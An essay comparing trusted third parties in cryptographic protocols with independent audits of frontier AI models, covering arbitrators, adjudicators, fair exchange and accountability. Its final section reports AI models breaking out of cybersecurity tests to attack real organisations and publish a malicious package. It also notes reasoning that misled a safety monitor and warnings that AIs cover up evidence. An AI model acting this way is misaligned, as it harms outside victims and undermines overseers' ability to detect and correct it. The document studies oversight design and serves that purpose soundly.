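# Trusted third parties in cryptographic protocols as a model for independent AI audits

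## The arbitrator, the judge and the AI auditor

A trusted third party is a person or organisation outside a transaction whose honesty the participants rely on but cannot fully check. Cryptographers, who design ways for people to deal with each other safely over networks, have worked with the idea for decades. Companies that build the most capable AI systems are now taking on outside auditors as third parties. In both fields, the problem is that one party has to act on another's claim when neither can show the other everything.

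*Applied Cryptography* (Schneier, 1996) describes Alice, who is selling a car to Bob, a stranger. Bob wants to pay by cheque. Alice cannot tell whether the cheque is good, so she wants it to clear before she hands over the title, the document that proves ownership. Bob does not want to give her a cheque until he has the title. A hospital is in a similar position when an AI company declares its new model safe. The company will not share the model's inner workings, and the hospital cannot give the company its patients' records to test the model on.

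Bringing in an outsider solves only part of the problem. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined private evidence on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic had the right to redact the rest, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but outside readers still had to take its word for much of the argument.

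### Protocols and their characters

In *Protocol Building Blocks*, the second chapter of his book, Schneier defines a protocol as a series of steps that two or more parties carry out to accomplish a task. Baking a cake alone is not a protocol unless someone else eats the cake. Everyone involved must know the steps in advance and agree to follow them. Each step must be unambiguous, and the protocol must specify an action for every possible situation.

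A cryptographic protocol uses cryptography, such as encryption or digital signatures, to prevent or detect eavesdropping and cheating. Ideally, nobody can do more or learn more than its steps allow. The participants may be friends, but the interesting cases are those in which they are not. LibreTexts' *Security Protocols* defines such a protocol as an exchange of messages that lets mutually distrustful parties achieve an objective. Third parties are common in these protocols. Distributing encryption keys, for instance, usually takes at least three participants, two who want to communicate and one whom both trust.

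Cryptographers name the participants in their protocols. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced Alice and Bob in a 1978 paper on public-key cryptography, when most of their colleagues wrote A and B. Other authors added more characters. Schneier lists ten, including Eve, who eavesdrops, and Mallory, who attacks actively. The list also includes Trent, the "trusted arbitrator", an outsider who takes part in every run of a protocol. Schneier also describes an adjudicator, a third party whom the others call in only when there is a dispute, but does not include one in the list. Later writers named this judge Judy.

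### Three ways to divide a cake

Schneier's essay *The Value of Self-Enforcing Protocols* begins with two people who want to split a piece of cake in half. They can ask somebody impartial, called Trent, to cut it. This is an arbitrated protocol. The two people don't have to trust each other as long as they both trust Trent, but Trent has to be there every time they split a piece of cake.

Alternatively, one of them cuts, and the other complains to a parent or a judge if the division looks unfair. This is an adjudicated protocol, and Judy hears the complaint. Schneier gives the high cost of arbitrators as the reason for splitting a protocol into an everyday part, which the two parties carry out alone, and a second part used only in disputes. Judy can establish that a cut was unfair only after it has happened, but the prospect of getting caught discourages the cutter. She also needs evidence,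 and little may remain if the cutter has already eaten the larger piece.

Children can divide something fairly without an outsider if one cuts and the other chooses. The cutter gets whatever the chooser leaves, and so has an incentive to cut evenly. Cut-and-choose is a self-enforcing protocol, which means that its own steps make cheating fail or expose it. In *Protocol Building Blocks*, Schneier calls this the best type of protocol because any attempt to cheat is immediately obvious and gains the cheater nothing, but he adds that not every situation has one.

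The essay also describes how the Greek government once taxed antiquities. The owner declared an object's value, and the state could either accept the tax on that figure or buy the object for it, so an owner who declared too little risked having to sell it for less than it was worth. A vote by show of hands is self-enforcing too, because everyone in the room can count, but it does away with the secret ballot and does not work for a large electorate. Removing the third party can therefore mean losing something it was there to protect, which with AI models is often confidentiality.

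Self-enforcing protocols also do not stop every kind of cheating. One person can still take the whole cake by force. In another of Schneier's examples, a storm mixes up a pirate crew's gold, and each pirate announces how much was his. If the claims add up to the pile, each takes what he claimed; if they do not, the captain keeps everything. No single pirate gains by lying, but the captain and one pirate can agree to throw off the total so that the captain keeps everything. A rule that prevents cheating by anyone acting alone can therefore fail against collusion, which is secret cooperation between a third party and one of the parties it is meant to check.

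### "Disinterested" and "trusted"

Trent and Judy have to meet the same two conditions. *Protocol Building Blocks* requires the third party to be disinterested, with no stake in the protocol and no particular allegiance to anyone in it. In the car sale, a lawyer can hold the title until the cheque clears, and Schneier expects the lawyer to behave because the fee is the same whether or not the cheque clears. Schneier also requires the third party to be trusted, meaning that everyone involved accepts what it says as true and what it does as correct, and counts on it to complete its part.

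In computer security, a "trusted" component is one that people have to rely on for a system to stay secure, so its failure could break the security of the whole system. *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces this sense of the word to the 1970s and 1980s and says that trusted components "are those that can hurt you". A component is called "trustworthy" only if there is evidence that it won't break the system's security. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, later based its designs on "roots of trust", which its 2004 glossary defined as components that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect their misbehavior.

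The two senses are connected because, if everyone accepts what Trent says as true, a false statement from Trent goes unchallenged and the people who act on it bear the loss. Calling an auditor trusted in the technical sense therefore means that it can harm those who rely on it without their being able to check. It leaves open whether the auditor deserves to be in that position. Gollmann worried that a general audience would hear "trusted" and understand "trustworthy", and people can easily make the same mistake when a company announces that a trusted outsider has examined its product.

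Disinterest is some evidence that a third party is trustworthy, but it is not enough. An auditor with no stake in the result may still lack the skill to find a problem or access to the part of the company where it lies.

### Who plays which part in an AI audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous check by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" here covers general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The developer cannot publish everything for the public to judge, because some of the material is trade secrets and some would help people steal or misuse the model. Developers already withhold details of how someone might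 use a model towards chemical or biological weapons, and a full description of a model's safeguards would help people break them.

Testing the public product is not enough, because some of the risk arises inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It covered AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, that the companies were using internally, so no customer could have run the tests. Even if a company disclosed everything, most people would need an expert to interpret the material and would still be relying on someone else.

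The developer plays Alice and claims that its model is safe enough to release or that its safeguards work. Bob is everyone who acts on that claim. These relying parties include users, insurers, investors, governments and members of the public who may never have chosen to use the product. An auditor who reviews every model before its release does Trent's job, and one whom others call in after an allegation of cheating does Judy's. Demand for auditors is growing. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December.

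Bob's position is weaker in an AI audit than in the textbook. Alice and Bob both know who their lawyer is and accept the steps. The public, which is in Bob's place, usually has no say, because the developer and the auditor settle the terms between themselves. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. The reviewers disclosed the terms, so readers could take the veto into account, but no relying party had agreed to it.

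### An outcome and a judgement

The comparison is loose in one important respect, because a protocol has a correct outcome that everyone can state beforehand. If the cheque clears, Bob gets the title; otherwise it goes back to Alice. Whether an AI system is "safe", by contrast, is a judgement about how likely various harms are, how bad they would be and how much of that risk is acceptable.

Developers also state their own claims in terms of likelihood. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is "very unlikely" in its models. Such misalignment would mean that a model was pursuing aims its developers did not intend, seriously and across the board, without anyone having noticed. If it did exist, the company thinks it "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe. It is hard to write a protocol whose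 next step depends on a judgment like "somewhat likely".

Honest parties can also disagree about such claims. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, so lack of access does not obviously explain the difference. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence in the companion assessment had several plausible readings, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. Judy's task in a protocol is to determine whether someone cheated, but in a disagreement of this kind, it may be that nobody did.

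This affects some parts of an audit more than others. Brundage and colleagues separate verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it. Their example of a claim to verify is the amount of computing power used to train a model. Such a claim is similar to Bob's cheque, since the figure is right or wrong and a developer who knowingly misstates it has cheated. The question of whether the model's remaining risks are acceptable is much less similar. The protocol roles should therefore be a better guide to the factual claims that support a safety case than to its overall conclusion. Auditors differ in how many of those claims they check for themselves, and Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to grade this.

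Another difference is that the protocol ends once the parties have exchanged the title and the money, while an AI developer keeps changing its model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor's accurate conclusion can therefore become misleading within days or weeks. Bob may then be relying on a verdict about an earlier version of the system.

People who cannot see the evidence still have to rely on someone, either an outsider, like Trent or Judy, or the developer itself. In a self-audit, the developer checks its own claims and reports the result. When does an outside auditor reduce the trust the public must extend, and when does it only move that trust to a single point of failure? What do relying parties lose when the developer audits itself?

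## What an arbitrator does, and which AI reviews work that way

An arbitrator can protect both sides of a deal only by controlling something that one of them wants. In Schneier's car sale that thing is the title, and the sale has four steps:

1. Alice gives the title to the lawyer.
2. Bob gives his cheque to Alice.
3. Alice deposits the cheque.
4. The lawyer waits for an agreed period and then gives the title to Bob. If the cheque fails to clear in that time, Alice shows the lawyer proof and gets the title back.

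The lawyer holds only the title to the car and never handles the money. Neither Alice nor Bob can get the title while the cheque is clearing, so Alice can give it up before she is paid, and Bob can write a cheque before he has the car. Alice needs the lawyer to keep the title from Bob until the cheque clears, and Bob needs the lawyer to keep it from Alice once she has his cheque. Unless Alice comes back with proof that the cheque failed, the lawyer gives the title to Bob.

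A bank can also act as the arbitrator, by guaranteeing Bob's payment. It puts a hold on enough of his money to cover the cheque and certifies it. Alice then exchanges the title for the certified cheque, which she trusts because the bank has the money.

Micali's *Fair Electronic Exchange with Invisible Trusted Parties* describes the equivalent for contracts. Suppose Alice sends Bob a signed offer to sell him her house and hears nothing. She can't safely sell it to anyone else, because Bob may later produce both signatures and claim the house. A clause that voids the offer after 24 hours doesn't solve this, since Bob can insist that he replied in time. With Trent, Alice and Bob each send their digital signature to him instead of to each other. Once Trent has both, he sends Alice's to Bob and Bob's to Alice. If only one arrives, he forwards nothing.

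Alice and Bob can do nearly everything in this protocol themselves, including agreeing on the wording, signing it and recognising a genuine signature. But if either held the other's signature, they could use it, so only Trent can keep both signatures from being used until he releases them.

Trent may have to check the goods as well as hold them. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner imagine two strangers who agree to swap electronic identity cards, but one sends the day's weather forecast instead. Trent can prevent this by comparing each item with what the other party asked for before he forwards anything. Pagnia and colleagues point out that one trusted machine could do the checking and another the exchange. AI reviews often split these two tasks, and it matters a good deal who does each.

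### Why two parties cannot manage it alone

Cryptographers call this kind of deal a fair exchange, meaning that either each side gets what the other promised or neither gets anything. Pagnia and colleagues also require that honest parties who both want the exchange end up with the right items, and that anyone who follows the steps eventually learns whether the exchange succeeded. Without these requirements, a protocol that always called the deal off or never finished would count as fair.

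No sequence of messages can achieve this without Trent, and Micali explains informally why. Neither side has what it wants at the start, and both must have it by the end. Messages travel one at a time, so at some point one side has the other's item while the other side is still waiting, and the side that is ahead can stop there.

Suppose Alice and Bob are exchanging signatures, and the last message that matters completes Alice's copy of Bob's signature. By then Bob already has hers and has nothing more to gain, so if he is dishonest he won't send it. Adding another round of messages doesn't help, because the longer protocol also has a last message that matters.

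In 1980, Even and Yacobi turned this into a proof, which Pagnia and colleagues retell. The proof assumes that a fair protocol without a third party exists and that it runs in rounds, each consisting of a message from Alice to Bob and one back. Round *n* is the one after which Alice first has enough information to obtain Bob's item. Bob distrusts her, so he will take part in round *n* only if an earlier round, *n′*, already gave him enough information to obtain hers. But then, after round *n′*, he could obtain her item and she could not yet obtain his. A fair protocol must rule this out, so the assumption is false.

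Pagnia and Gärtner reached the same conclusion in 1999 by another route, and *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) cites their result as a "foundational truth". *Two Party Fair Exchange* explains how they linked fair exchange to consensus, the problem of getting separate computers to agree on something. If messages can take arbitrarily long, Alice cannot tell whether Bob is slow or has quit, and no deterministic method (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee agreement. A deterministic protocol for fair exchange between two parties would provide such a method, so it cannot exist under those conditions. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even on a network with predictable delays, fair exchange needs an identified participant whom all the others can trust in advance.

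Protocols that use randomness can get close to a fair exchange without Trent, if the parties accept some uncertainty and a lot of extra work. Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985), in *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts*, had the parties reveal the necessary secrets one bit at a time, so that at every stage each needs about as much computation as the other to work out the rest. Someone who quits just after receiving a bit has only about half as much work left as the person they cheated, but this relies on the two having similar computers. The protocol in *Two Party Fair Exchange* puts the real exchange in one of many rounds, and neither side knows beforehand which one. In its worked example, each round has a 1 in 12,000 chance of success, and a cheated party may need a month of computing to recover what the other withheld.

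The theorem concerns items that the recipient can check against a description, such as a signature on a known contract, so none of this proves that AI companies need outside auditors. Pagnia and colleagues note that even for ordinary software, a promise of "high performance" is too vague to verify formally. A promise that a model is "safe" is no more precise. The difficulty of going first does carry over to AI. A developer that publishes its private test results cannot take them back, and people who use the model before seeing any evidence have already accepted the risk. An arbitrator could hold the model back while someone examined the evidence in private.

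### Who can hold back a model

An AI reviewer fully plays Trent's role only if it can block a model's release. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) states the general condition that the third party needs enough leverage over the others to enforce the exchange if one of them tries to back out. Usually the developer controls its own release, as if Alice kept the car's title and decided for herself when the cheque had cleared.

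The US government took a step towards Trent's role on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told several departments to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, with the help of a classified process for measuring their cybersecurity capabilities. Participating developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", so the review can come before even a limited release. The government also helps choose which partners get early access.

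The order gives no one an arbitrator's power to block a release. It disclaims any authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers can decline to take part, and nothing in the order stops a participating developer from releasing its model after the 30 days, whatever the reviewers find.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power and issued an export control directive that suspended all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models at the time. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the directive covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said that to comply it would have to disable both models abruptly for every customer,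 including Americans.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) ties the ban to cybersecurity concerns. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department acted after reviewing national security concerns. This is a much looser condition than the one an arbitrator applies when waiting for a cheque to clear.

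The withdrawal came after the models' release, so it was more like taking back the title than holding it. Pagnia and colleagues call an item revocable if a trusted third party can cancel it after delivery, as some payment systems allow. Revocation can come too late to be useful, as when an airline ticket is cancelled after the passenger has flown. The government could have Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn because Anthropic could switch off its customers' access, but it could not undo what those customers had already done with the models. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, a directive cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded, so an arbitrator must act before the model is released.

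In the June events, the voluntary review had a fixed period and included no power to withhold a model. The export controls worked as a veto, but they were not part of that review. A developer could therefore complete the review and still not know whether the government would later use its other powers.

### Secret steps

Participants in a protocol are supposed to know its steps, including those the third party follows. Pagnia and colleagues treat this as part of what it means for Trent to be trustworthy. If Alice and Bob know which protocol he is running, they have some assurance that he is not conspiring with one of them. In practice, most people can't inspect Trent's procedures, so they rely on experts who can.

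Twenty-eight advocacy groups from across the political spectrum wrote to the president in September 2026 to complain that the government was keeping its review framework confidential. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for national security, but wanted it to publish the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest AI companies could disadvantage smaller developers and make it easier for the companies under review to influence their reviewer.

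Because of the secrecy, the public does not know what a completed review means, while a developer in the programme at least knows what the government has asked of it. Some test questions need to stay secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. But that does not justify hiding who makes the decision, which risks the review covers or what happens after a bad result.

### What an arbitrator costs

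Schneier lists five problems with putting an arbitrator on a computer network. People who distrust each other are likely to distrust a faceless third party too. Someone has to pay for the arbitrator. Every transaction takes longer, and the arbitrator becomes a bottleneck because all transactions pass through it. It is also an attractive target for anyone who wants to subvert the system, because everyone has to trust it. All five problems apply to government review of AI models, though not equally.

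Trust is the hardest to arrange. The car lawyer gets the same fee whatever happens, but the US government buys AI, regulates it and wants to use it. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract when it announced Claude Mythos, the model that prompted plans for the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank, told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, though he welcomed that the process was voluntary. The June withdrawal shows how much a company in such a dispute has at stake, but not that Londoño was right about motives.

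Private reviewers face the same problem. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on reducing risks from AI. Those critics see the evaluators' concern about AI risk as an allegiance. A reviewer without that concern might satisfy them but might alarm other people.

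Delay was the main issue in drafting the order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says that a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days with a model and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order allows 30. Trump had refused to sign the earlier version because he did not want to hinder the American lead over China. In the car sale, the waiting period depends on how long a cheque takes to clear. Nobody has a comparable figure for how long it takes to find a dangerous ability in a new model, so the 30 days look more like a compromise than an estimate of the time needed.

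A third party who takes part in every transaction is expensive partly because, as Micali observes, it must run around the clock, keep proof that it did its job each time and insure itself against mistakes. An AI reviewer would also need scarce specialists and secure computers. Adding reviewers would ease the bottleneck, but Schneier notes that it also raises the cost, and Micali warns that trusting many sites is very different from trusting one. A government office with early access to several companies' best models is also an obvious target for attackers trying to steal one. The order subjects that access to cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements but leaves the details to the framework.

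Reviewing less is one way to keep these costs down. The White House said it was not overseeing all new models, and the order's tests cover only cybersecurity. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon, or pursued aims its developer did not intend, could go through this process without anyone checking for either problem.

### Reviewers who certify but cannot block

Most outside reviewers of AI models do not decide whether a model is released. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such assessments as a way to confirm or build confidence in safety claims and to supplement the developer's expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as providing additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. In both descriptions, the evaluator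 checks claims as Trent does, but the developer keeps control of the release.

This makes the evaluator more like a notary. Schneier counts a notary as an arbitrator whose job is to convince Bob that Alice signed a document voluntarily and with her own hand. The notary doesn't keep the document or vouch for the bargain in it. If someone later challenges the signature, the notary can testify in court.

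An AI evaluator may not be free to publish its findings. Brundage and colleagues found that the results of outside audits mostly reach the public through system cards, the documents in which developers describe their new models, and that these often give little detail about the auditors' methods. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over publication. Some agreements contain an exit clause, which lets the developer stop a report from appearing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that such clauses may encourage companies to take part but can leave the public with only a statement that a review took place. The terms vary, and METR did not need the four participating companies' approval to publish its *Frontier Risk Report*.

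In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of whether developers act on evaluators' findings when the evaluators cannot block a release. They collected 449 evaluation reports issued by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning they were empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

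The researchers then searched for company responses to 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if it was a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had publicly linked it to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

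The 86% would include any fault that a developer fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without crediting the evaluator, so it is not the share of warnings that companies ignored. The sample also includes academic work that no company had commissioned or promised to answer. The true rate of response is therefore probably higher than 14%, perhaps much higher. But a hospital or an insurer can see only the public record, where a quiet fix looks the same as no fix. Casper and his colleagues recommend formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, drawing on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transport. If developers had to answer each finding, relying parties could see what happened to the warning, though the evaluator still could not stop a release.

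A certifier can also gain the power to block a transaction if enough people insist on its certificate. If Alice won't hand over the title without a certified cheque, Bob's bank can end the sale by refusing to certify one, even though it has no authority over her. Hospitals and insurers could give an auditor similar power over a developer by declining to use or cover any model without a satisfactory audit. People who never bought the model have no such leverage, even though they may bear some of the risk.

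## What a judge does, and the evidence a judge needs

People who cannot block a model's release may still be able to complain afterwards, if they have evidence and someone will hear the complaint. In an adjudicated protocol, the person who hears complaints is Judy, the judge. To sign a contract, Alice and Bob agree on the terms and both sign, and usually nothing more happens. If Bob later denies that he agreed, they go to Judy, each presents evidence, and she rules. In a good protocol, the evidence shows her whether anyone cheated and, if so, who.

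A judge's ruling depends on what the parties kept. Schneier describes a contract that Alice and Bob sign in small steps. In each signed message, the sender accepts a slightly higher probability that the contract is binding, perhaps 2% at first, then 5%, and so on up to 100%. If one of them stops partway, the other takes the last signed message to a judge, who picks a random number between 0 and 1 before seeing the contract. The contract binds both parties if the number is below the probability in the message, and neither if it is above. The judge needs the signed message to rule, but doesn't have to find out who stopped or why.

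### Keeping the third party on call

Fair exchange needs a third party, but the third party does not have to take part every time. In 1997, N. Asokan, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner published protocols in which two people exchange items directly and contact the third party only if something goes wrong. They called the approach optimistic, because it works best where most people behave correctly most of the time. Asokan (1998), in *Fairness in Electronic Commerce*, sets out a version for signing contracts. Its normal run has four messages:

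1. Alice picks a secret random number and computes a fingerprint of it, from which nobody can work out the number. She signs a message containing the contract, the fingerprint and the identities of Bob, herself and the third party, and sends it to Bob.
2. Bob picks a secret number of his own. He signs Alice's message together with the fingerprint of his number and sends the result back.
3. Alice sends Bob her number.
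4. Bob sends Alice his.

Anyone who can show both signed messages and both numbers has a valid contract, and the third party never learns that it exists.

Alice can use the abort run if she sends the first message and gets no reply. She asks the third party to cancel, and it gives her a signed abort token as a guarantee that it has not completed this contract and never will. Either Alice or Bob can use the recovery run if they hold both signed messages but not the other's number. The third party countersigns the two messages, and the result counts as a valid contract. The first request to arrive determines the outcome for both. If Bob has already recovered the contract, Alice gets a copy of it when she asks to cancel. If Alice has already cancelled, Bob gets the abort token when he asks to recover.

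Suppose Alice sends her number in step 3 and Bob stops responding. He can now prove that she signed, but she doesn't yet have proof that he did. She takes the two signed messages to the third party and gets a countersigned contract. Bob cannot cancel the exchange first, because only Alice, who started it, may abort it.

Earlier optimistic protocols used a deadline instead of an abort run. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner explain in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* that a long deadline left one side waiting without knowing the outcome, while a short one could expire before the other side could recover. With the abort run, either side can force the exchange to end at any time, as long as it can reach the third party.

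The third party can still cheat, for example by giving Alice an abort token and Bob a completed contract. If Bob then tries to enforce the contract, Alice can produce the token. An honest third party would never sign both for the same deal, so the two signatures together prove that it cheated. But if the third party ignores a request, Alice has no evidence of it. Asokan's remedy is to add another party, such as witnesses who can see every request and reply.

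Keeping the third party on call also has a drawback. Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) proved in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* that in any fair, optimistic and timely protocol, a signer who waits for the other side gives that side an advantage. In Asokan's protocol, for example, once Alice receives Bob's first message, she can either complete the contract or cancel it, and she can look for a better offer while Bob waits.

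### When a verdict is sound

The third party in a recovery run hands over a contract, but a judge in the ordinary sense has to say who was at fault. Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, proposed a general definition of this task. They had in mind protocols that rely on parties such as notaries and election authorities, who have more reason to follow the rules if someone can hold them to account. The judge examines the evidence from a run of the protocol and has to meet two conditions:

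- The judge never blames an honest party.
- Whenever misbehaviour causes the protocol to miss its goal, the judge blames at least one party who misbehaved.

A judge can easily meet the first condition alone by never blaming anyone, or the second alone by always blaming everyone.

The second condition covers only failures of the goal, not every dishonest act. In *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants*, Morio and Künnemann (2020) point out that a dishonest party may follow every step, or break the rules over a hidden channel, so no judge can catch every dishonest party. The definition they use therefore concerns only the parties who caused the failure, and it requires the protocol to make them leave publicly observable evidence. In earlier work, Künnemann and two colleagues identified significant weaknesses in the 2010 definition when several parties misbehave together.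 Those weaknesses matter for AI because a failure may involve both a developer and its contractors.

A simple case shows why a judge needs records from before the dispute. Suppose a contractor runs tests for an AI developer, and the log of one test is missing. The developer may have deleted it, or the contractor may never have sent it. If all the other evidence is the same in both cases, Judy has to give the same verdict in both. If she blames either party, she may be blaming an honest one. If she blames neither, the party at fault escapes blame. She could truthfully say that one of them is at fault, but she can't punish anyone on that basis.

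A receipt that the developer signed when the log arrived would settle the question, because the contractor could not have forged the developer's signature. The log should also be tamper-evident, so that any later change shows. For example, each entry can include a fingerprint of the entry before it. These records should be made before a dispute begins, because after that both sides know which version of events would help them. If Judy accepts later records, someone can use them to frame an honest party, but if she rejects them and has no others, she may be unable to blame anyone.

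MPI-SWS, a German research institute for software systems, applied this principle in PeerReview, which lets the computers in a network inspect each other's records. It guarantees that they eventually detect every fault of the kinds it covers, which discourages selfish behaviour. Morio and Künnemann object that PeerReview needs all communication to be observable, which is unrealistic when the participants may be hiding something. An AI developer's staff can likewise make agreements in conversations that aren't logged.

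### What it takes to deter cheating

A judge who cannot prevent cheating may still discourage it. If *G* is the gain from cheating, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty, cheating pays whenever *G* is greater than *p* × *F*. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by hiding a bad test result and has a 5% chance of detection. The penalty must exceed $100 million ÷ 0.05, or $2 billion, to make hiding the result unprofitable. Making the developer also give back the gain would lower that figure only to $1.9 billion, whereas raising the chance of detection to 50% instead would lower it to $200 million.

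Detection here has to mean that someone notices, someone opens a case, the evidence survives, and the judge reaches a verdict. If each step has an even chance of happening, the chance of all four is only about 6%. Better records raise the odds of the last two steps but don't help if nobody opens a case.

The penalty can include a fine, lost customers and a damaged reputation, and Morio and Künnemann think that detection alone is usually enough to deter cheating. That is more plausible for a notary, whose business depends on trust, than for a developer whose customers have few alternatives. The calculation also assumes that someone weighs whether to cheat. Many accidents involve no such decision, although a company may still spend more on preventing them to avoid a penalty.

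### The Anthropic incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company was testing the models' hacking skills in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 outside systems ran it.

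The goal of keeping the models inside the test environment had not been met, so a judge would have to say whether Anthropic, Irregular or both had misbehaved. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to prevent a repeat, but it doesn't establish who misbehaved. Irregular was running its own investigation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

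The victims could not have called for an inquiry. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic found the incidents itself by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a break-out by its own models. METR's investigation depends on an agreement that Anthropic chose to sign, so METR could not have started one without the company's consent.

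A whistleblower who knows about an incident that neither the victims nor any auditor has noticed can take it to a regulator or a journalist, and so start a case that the developer would rather avoid. The whistleblower still needs documents, because a judge who must never blame an honest party cannot convict on one person's word.

Anthropic announced the agreement with METR in September 2026. It gives METR wide access to transcripts of what a model wrote and did, including those from outside the period of the incidents. METR can also question Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

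Much of this matches METR's proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents, published on 28 July, two days before Anthropic's disclosure. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to see complete transcripts, interview staff and run the models involved to try to reproduce the behaviour. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

Anthropic holds the transcripts, so METR depends on the company for a complete set. Even a developer acting in good faith can fail to provide one. While gathering material for METR in August, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that its July search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR's request for records therefore led Anthropic to find an incident before the investigation had begun, but it was still Anthropic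 that noticed the gap. If the company had given an outsider a signed count of its test runs at the time, METR could have checked for itself whether the search covered them all.

The models themselves are another threat to the records. METR warned in October that AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as they protect other security-critical systems. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done.

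Logs are better evidence of what a model did than of why. In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the system outputs from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task.

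Those written statements can also mislead an automated judge. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. With Mythos 5's reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Investigators therefore need to run the model under altered conditions as well as read its explanations. In July, Anthropic said its talks with METR covered this kind of access.

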